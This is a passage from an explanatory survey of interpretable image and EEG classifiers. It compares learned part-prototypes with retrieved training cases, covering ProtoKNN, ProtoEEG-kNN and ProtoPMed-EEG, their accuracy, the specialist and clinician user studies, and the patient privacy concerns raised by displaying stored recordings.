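The improvement would still not help in every setting. The classifier is right on 88.59% of the CUB test photographs, so a person who accepted every prediction would be correct that often. At the same rate, the group that saw five species would be correct about 76% of the time and the group that saw one species about 83%. The five-species group would do worse because it rejects a fifth of the correct predictions, which would be far more common than incorrect ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a display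 could reduce users' confidence enough to harm urgent decisions.

The display is also only partly faithful. The neighbours it shows affect the final score through the comparator, but they don't explain the probabilities the original classifier supplied, and the calculation used ten species although people saw only five. A plain kNN could use the same layout with fewer complications by showing the nearest photograph from each species that received votes.

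### Parts without learned prototypes

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr compare parts without learned prototypes. Every patch they display comes from a stored photograph used in the vote, and the viewer can see the rest of that photograph. Like plain kNN, they have no projection gap.

Storing cases also lets a designer add, remove or swap photographs without retraining, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest as a way to debug a classifier. ProtoPNet's last layer, by contrast, has weights for a fixed list of species.

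Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023) combine both designs in *This Looks like It Rather than That* to address this limitation of ProtoPNet. They point out that ProtoPNet's training is specific to a linear last layer, which causes problems when photographs may belong to unknown classes. Their ProtoKNN keeps part-prototypes but replaces the last layer with a kNN. It describes each photograph by its similarities to the part-prototypes and retrieves the stored photographs with the most similar descriptions.

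In the toy example, the new bird's description would be its similarities to the four prototypes: 4.61 for the redcap head, 3.04 for the redcap wing, 2.49 for the barwing head and 3.93 for the barwing wing. A stored photograph with four similar numbers would count as a near neighbour, even if its background were quite different. The method uses the learned part-prototypes to measure similarity and the stored cases to decide the label.

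In the accuracy figures collected for PCNN, ProtoKNN beats the best part-prototype network with an ordinary last layer by 0.4 points on CUB and 1.3 on Stanford Cars. An explanation could show the retrieved photographs, the matched parts or both, but a viewer would need both to follow the whole computation. The parts would still need the tests of placement and meaning that ProtoPNet's crops often failed.

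Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, retrieve training images after an ordinary network makes a prediction and highlight the parts that matter, for example to explain why it mistook a leopard for a cheetah. They argue that highlighting parts makes such explanations more detailed. *This part looks alike this* (2025) applies a related idea to a small set of real training cases, which serve as prototypes. Its method identifies the important parts of both the prototype and the case it explains.

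A box on a retrieved photograph can be as misplaced as a ProtoPNet crop, because the cells it marks have the same wide receptive fields. Unlike a crop, though, the box leaves the rest of the photograph visible. If the box lands on a branch, the viewer can recognize the branch and still compare the two birds.

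## A direct comparison in epilepsy diagnosis

Nguyen and colleagues compared classifiers that use whole photographs with classifiers that match parts, and all of them stored real training cases. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) instead compared learned prototypes with stored training cases. Their two main models both compare whole brain recordings, but one keeps a set of learned prototypes and the other keeps every training case. To build the second, called ProtoEEG-kNN, they trained a prototype network to detect signs of epilepsy, then replaced its prototypes with the entire training set.

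### The task and the recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain. To diagnose epilepsy, neurologists look for interictal epileptiform discharges, which are brief abnormal events between seizures. These vary widely in shape and location, and harmless activity can look much like them.

The dataset has 16,499 one-second recordings, each with 37 channels of 128 values, or 4,736 values per recording. Eight specialist physicians independently judged whether each recording contained a discharge, and they were unanimous on only about a fifth of the recordings. The label is therefore the share of physicians who voted yes, from 0/8 to 8/8. When Tang and colleagues need a yes-or-no label, they count four or more votes as yes.

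The training set has 12,411 recordings, the validation set 2,151 and the test set 1,937. No patient appears in more than one set, so a test recording can't match a training recording of the same person.

The group's previous model, *ProtoEEGNet*, had 108 prototypes, 12 for each of the nine possible vote counts, and each prototype represented a whole recording. The model was about as accurate as SpikeNet, the ordinary network it was built on (AUROC 0.861 versus 0.855). But it merged all the channels into one vector of 128 numbers, so it could not show which channels made two recordings similar. The paper also lists as a limitation that it is hard to ensure at least one prototype represents each recording well.

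### Comparing two recordings channel by channel

ProtoEEG-kNN processes each channel separately and compares it with the same channel of a stored recording in four ways:

- latent similarity: the cosine similarity between the vectors that the network computes for the two channels
- range similarity: 1 − |difference in range| / (largest range − smallest range in the training set)
- variance similarity: the same formula with variance in place of range
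- frequency similarity: a constant / (distance between the two frequency spectra + ε)

Range reflects the height of the waves, and variance separates erratic activity from a flat background. The frequency spectrum, which measures how much of the signal is slow or fast, reflects rhythm and sharpness. Tang and colleagues chose these three statistics on the advice of specialists. A channel's similarity is a weighted average of the four numbers, with weights learned in training.

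The 37 channels do not count equally. To weight a channel, the model sets all the others to zero and has SpikeNet estimate from that channel alone whether there is a discharge. It then scales the 37 estimates so that they add up to 1. The similarity of two recordings is

similarity = sum over all channels of (channel weight × channel similarity)

Suppose a recording had only three channels, with a discharge in the first, and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A stored recording with channel similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would score 0.78. Another with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 would score 0.50, although its plain average is higher. The weights reduce the influence of the background, which counts as much as the bird in the kNN on bird photographs. The display shows the weights as bars beside the channels and on a map of the head, so a doctor can see which channels counted most in the comparison.

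The weights come only from the new recording, so the measure is asymmetric. If the stored recording has a second discharge in a channel where the new one is quiet, that channel has a small weight and the mismatch has little effect on the measure, even though a doctor might consider the two recordings quite different.

### Replacing the prototypes with the training set

The first version of the model, EEG-ProtoPNet, is trained in the same stages as ProtoPNet, but with loss terms adapted to vote shares. One term pulls each recording and the closest prototype with the same vote share together. The pull is proportional to that share, so it is strongest for recordings that all eight experts marked and zero for those that nobody marked. Another term pushes recordings away from prototypes with other vote shares, and this push grows with the difference in votes.

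After training, Tang and colleagues remove the prototypes and the last layer but keep the rest of the network unchanged. Every training recording becomes a prototype, represented by its own channel vectors, ranges, variances and spectra. The model finds the ten most similar recordings and averages their vote shares. They chose ten because it gave higher validation accuracy than 5, 15 or 20.

For example, if the ten neighbours had 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3 votes, the total would be 59 out of a possible 80, so the model would output 0.74 and report a discharge. The output also estimates how divided experts would be, since 0.74 corresponds to about six votes out of eight.

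ProtoEEG-kNN uses its learned prototypes only during training, to help shape the space in which it later compares recordings. ProtoKNN, by contrast, still uses its part-prototypes for every new image.

One reviewer of the paper objected that the required computing power would grow exponentially with the size of the dataset. Tang and colleagues replied that it grows linearly. On one graphics processor, the swap increases the time to process the whole test set from about two seconds to about six.

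### Accuracy and agreement with the annotators

Tang and colleagues compared the two versions with SpikeNet and with three other kNN classifiers. One of these, deep kNN, uses SpikeNet features retrained with a 2020 method by Zhuang and colleagues for medical images. This deep kNN is unrelated to Papernot and McDaniel's layer-by-layer method. R² measures how well a model's outputs match the annotators' vote shares, where 1 is a perfect match.

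| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on frequency spectra | 70.72% | 0.720 | 0.209 |
| kNN on range, variance and spectra | 74.39% | 0.733 | 0.210 |
| SpikeNet | 77.12% | 0.844 | 0.429 |
| Deep kNN | 77.16% | 0.805 | 0.341 |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, before the swap | 80.24% | 0.866 | 0.207 |
| ProtoEEG-kNN, after the swap | 81.15% | 0.876 | 0.529 |

The swap raised accuracy by 0.91 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,937 test recordings. Each version's accuracy varied by about 0.3 points across three training runs. All the runs used the same split of a single dataset, which a reviewer pointed out makes such differences hard to judge. The safest conclusion is that storing every case did not lower accuracy.

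Deep kNN also compares each input with stored training recordings, yet it is about three points less accurate than EEG-ProtoPNet, so storing every case does not by itself make a classifier accurate. Training with prototypes evidently produced a better space for comparisons, and the final model kept that space after its prototypes were removed.

The rise in R² from 0.207 to 0.529 is much larger. If R² has its usual definition, the squared error against the vote shares fell by about 41%. But the swap also replaced the last layer with an average of real vote shares, so the improvement may have little to do with the examples. EEG-ProtoPNet had a higher AUROC than SpikeNet but less than half its R². It was therefore good at ranking recordings with a discharge above those without one, and its weakness was probably the scale of its outputs. Fitting a simple correction to those outputs on the validation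 set might have closed much of the gap without storing any extra recordings. Tang and colleagues do not report such a test. Part of the gain could also be a real improvement that AUROC doesn't measure, such as telling a recording with five votes from one with eight.

The channel weights and three statistics in the similarity measure did not measurably improve accuracy. When Tang and colleagues removed them, leaving only the latent similarity, accuracy was 81.09% and AUROC rose slightly, to 0.885. They argue that these additions produce much closer matches without meaningfully reducing performance. The evidence for closer matches is an illustration with one recording, because the specialists who judged the matches did not see any from the reduced models.

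### Which match looks closest to a specialist

Four board-certified neurologists, with 2 to 16 years of experience, and one clinical neurophysiology fellow ranked four candidate matches for each of 100 test recordings by their similarity to the recording. Three candidates were the top matches from ProtoEEG-kNN, deep kNN and EEG-ProtoPNet, and the fourth was a random recording with the same label. The candidates appeared in random order, and the specialists did not know where each one came from.

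| Source of the match | Ranked closest | Plackett–Luce weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% | 0.462 (0.427–0.501) |
| Deep kNN | 37.0% | 0.333 (0.298–0.368) |
| Random recording, same label | 10.4% | 0.128 (0.111–0.144) |
| EEG-ProtoPNet | 5.2% | 0.078 (0.065–0.088) |

The Plackett–Luce weights use the full rankings. In any group of candidates, the estimated chance that one ranks first is its weight divided by the sum of the group's weights. If the group contained only ProtoEEG-kNN and EEG-ProtoPNet, the case retrieved by ProtoEEG-kNN would rank first about 86% of the time.

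Both versions use the same network and similarity measure, so this comparison isolates the effect of the swap better than most comparisons between kNN and prototypes do. Only the swap can explain the improvement from 5% to 47%, because EEG-ProtoPNet already had the channel weights, although Tang and colleagues also credit the channel weights in their reply to the reviewers.

The comparison does not test whole images against parts, because every candidate was a whole recording. It is relevant to whether candidates are stored or learned and to how many there are, but the swap changed both at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

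#### The effect of the larger pool

Projection had tied each learned prototype to a real training recording, which the specialists judged. ProtoEEG-kNN's store contains all the training recordings, including those. If the similarity measure agreed perfectly with the specialists, the larger store would never give a worse match and would nearly always give a better one.

The paper does not state how many prototypes EEG-ProtoPNet had. One reviewer asked whether it was 108, as in *ProtoEEGNet*, and Tang and colleagues answered only that they require prototypes for every vote count. If it was 108, the swap made the pool 115 times as large. Even 108 recordings picked at random from the training set would exclude the closest training recording 99% of the time. One would therefore expect the retrieved case to win by a large margin because of pool size alone, whether or not learning makes prototypes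 worse.

How much closer the best match gets depends on how many ways the recordings can vary. For n points spread evenly through a space of D dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to

n^(−1/D)

Halving that distance in D dimensions takes 2^D times as many points. A pool 115 times as large shortens the distance by about 91% in two dimensions, 38% in ten and only 9% in fifty. Real recordings are not spread evenly, but the formula shows why a few prototypes represent very diverse cases poorly, and why adding cases eventually helps little.

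Deep kNN's results support the view that the size of the store matters most here. It was less accurate than EEG-ProtoPNet, but it had thousands of recordings to choose from, and its matches were ranked first seven times as often. ProtoEEG-kNN also retrieves from the training set, so its further lead over deep kNN must come from a better feature space or similarity measure.

#### Why the prototype lost to a random recording

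Pool size cannot explain why the learned prototypes did worse than random recordings. Picking the most similar of even a dozen candidates should work better than picking one at random, if the similarity measure is reasonably good.

Part of the reason may be that the random recording always had the right label, since all 100 reference recordings had at least six votes for a discharge. The nearest prototype could have had fewer. The training may also favour unusual prototypes, because one term in its objective pushes prototypes apart and another pushes recordings away from prototypes with different vote shares. Medical students likewise accepted heart-recording prototypes less often when a network had learned them from diagnostic labels.

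Because the set is small, the same few prototypes must also have appeared repeatedly across the 100 trials, so a handful of poor ones could account for most of the losses. The 5.2% may therefore depend heavily on one trained model, and another training run might do better or worse than random.

An experiment could separate the causes by keeping the network fixed and comparing the learned prototypes with an equal number of randomly chosen training recordings. If the random set gave closer matches, the problem would be how training selects prototypes. If the two did equally well, the advantage of ProtoEEG-kNN would come from having more recordings to choose from. Tang and colleagues nearly concede the second point when they suggest shrinking the set of stored recordings by clustering, or by dropping repeated recordings of the same patient, which might make the matches worse.

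#### Resemblance and diagnosis

The specialists judged resemblance but did not make a diagnosis or decide whether to accept a prediction, so the study cannot show whether closer matches would help them find mistakes. With bird photographs, whole training images that closely resembled the input made people more willing to accept wrong labels. A close match to a recording with the wrong label could persuade a neurologist in the same way.

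The study also excluded recordings that divide the experts, which are the ones doctors would most want help with, and recordings with no discharge, which are part of any real workload. Tang and colleagues required at least six votes out of eight so that the specialists would have a clear pattern to match.

The ranking also did not test faithfulness. ProtoEEG-kNN's top match contributes to the decision, but it supplies only one of the ten vote shares that the model averages. The paper's illustration shows two matches and omits the other eight.

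The ten neighbours may also come from fewer than ten patients, because the dataset contains about ten recordings per patient and the method as described lets several recordings of one patient vote. A doctor who sees ten similar recordings might mistake them for ten independent cases.

### An earlier system that clinicians used

A study of another EEG classifier, ProtoPMed-EEG, did measure whether people's answers improved. Barnett, Guo and colleagues introduced this prototype network for patients in intensive care in *Mapping the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). It sorts recordings into seizures, four kinds of rhythmic or periodic activity that can resemble seizures, and a category for everything else. The user study was published as *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (2024).

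Each of its 45 prototypes is a whole sample, represented by the vector of a complete 50-second recording, which is made by joining the outputs for five 10-second stretches. Each category has five prototypes, and each of the 15 pairs of categories has one for recordings that fall between the two. The only candidates for projection were the 10,641 training samples that at least 20 experts had labelled.

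The interface shows three prototypes for each new recording, along with the experts' votes on each prototype and the points it adds to the class score. In one example, a similarity of 0.911 times a class weight of 0.430 gives 0.392 points. The interface also shows the model's prediction and a map that places the recording among other cases.

Eight people who were not EEG experts took part, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the system and once without. Participants were randomly assigned to use the system first or second. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each of the six categories.

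Mean accuracy rose from 47% without the system to 71% with it. All eight people improved, by between 11 and 39 points. The five who worked without the system first gained 27 points on average, and the three who used it first gained 20. Practice may account for that difference, since it would raise the first group's gain and lower the second's. The average of the two groups' gains is about 23 points, so practice can't explain most of the improvement.

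The study still does not show that the prototypes caused the improvement. Participants saw the model's predictions and probabilities along with the examples, and no group saw the predictions alone. A participant who ignored the prototypes and copied the model's prediction would also have improved if the model was more accurate than they were. One participant said it was "useful to have the probabilities".

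Two other comments concern the small number of prototypes. One participant wanted a more diverse set, and another thought that the system struggled most to find comparable recordings. Barnett and colleagues had already warned that with too few prototypes, users will not clearly see the resemblance to a new recording, while too many can cause overfitting, duplicates and a less orderly space of comparisons. ProtoEEG-kNN avoids this trade-off by training with a limited set and retrieving from the full one.

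Neither of the two EEG studies compared how retrieved cases and learned prototypes affect decisions. Specialists in the ranking study compared the two kinds of example without making any decisions, and Barnett and colleagues' participants made decisions without seeing retrieved cases. An experiment could test this by giving the same clinicians the same predictions, some of them wrong, with no examples, with learned prototypes or with retrieved recordings.

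### Showing one patient's record to another patient's doctor

Every example in these systems comes from a patient. Barnett and colleagues' interface shows ten seconds of brain activity from each displayed case and a chart of the frequencies over ten minutes. A hospital could review each of 45 prototypes and ask the patients for permission, but ProtoEEG-kNN might show a doctor any of 12,411 recordings.

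Most viewers can learn little about a patient from a one-second EEG trace without a name. The privacy risk is also lower for these EEGs because the data were already released with another paper. The risk is greater for a face, a photograph of skin or a scan with a rare abnormality, and it grows when the display adds an age, a date or a diagnosis.

*ProtoEEGNet* warns that attackers might recreate training samples from the model or infer facts about the patients, and leaves the question for later work. If a classifier displays its stored cases, attackers don't need to recreate them, because anyone who can submit many different inputs can collect the recordings it returns.

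The risk would remain without the display, because the model needs the stored data to classify. Tang and colleagues define ProtoEEG-kNN as storing the full Fourier transform of each channel, from which anyone can calculate the original trace exactly. The similarity formula uses only the transform's magnitudes, so storing those alone would give the same predictions and discard the timing information needed for an exact reconstruction.

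Tang and colleagues suggested making the store smaller for speed, which would also expose fewer records. Clustering could reduce the number of patients involved. Dropping repeated recordings of the same patient would still include every patient but show less of each one's data. Either step makes close matches rarer.

Designers could also limit which recordings doctors see. Barnett and colleagues restricted their prototypes to well-labelled samples, and a similar filter could restrict the display to patients who have agreed to it. All the recordings would still count in the vote, and the doctor would see the closest permitted one among the ten. For some inputs, none of the ten would be permitted, so the doctor would see no recording.

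Another option is to alter the recording before displaying it, or to generate an artificial one with the same medical features. Either could hide the patient's identity, but the doctor would no longer see a real case. The model would compare the input with one recording and display another, which is the kind of mismatch that projection removes. A designer would have to check that the displayed recording gets nearly the same similarity score as the original and still has the feature that made the case worth showing.
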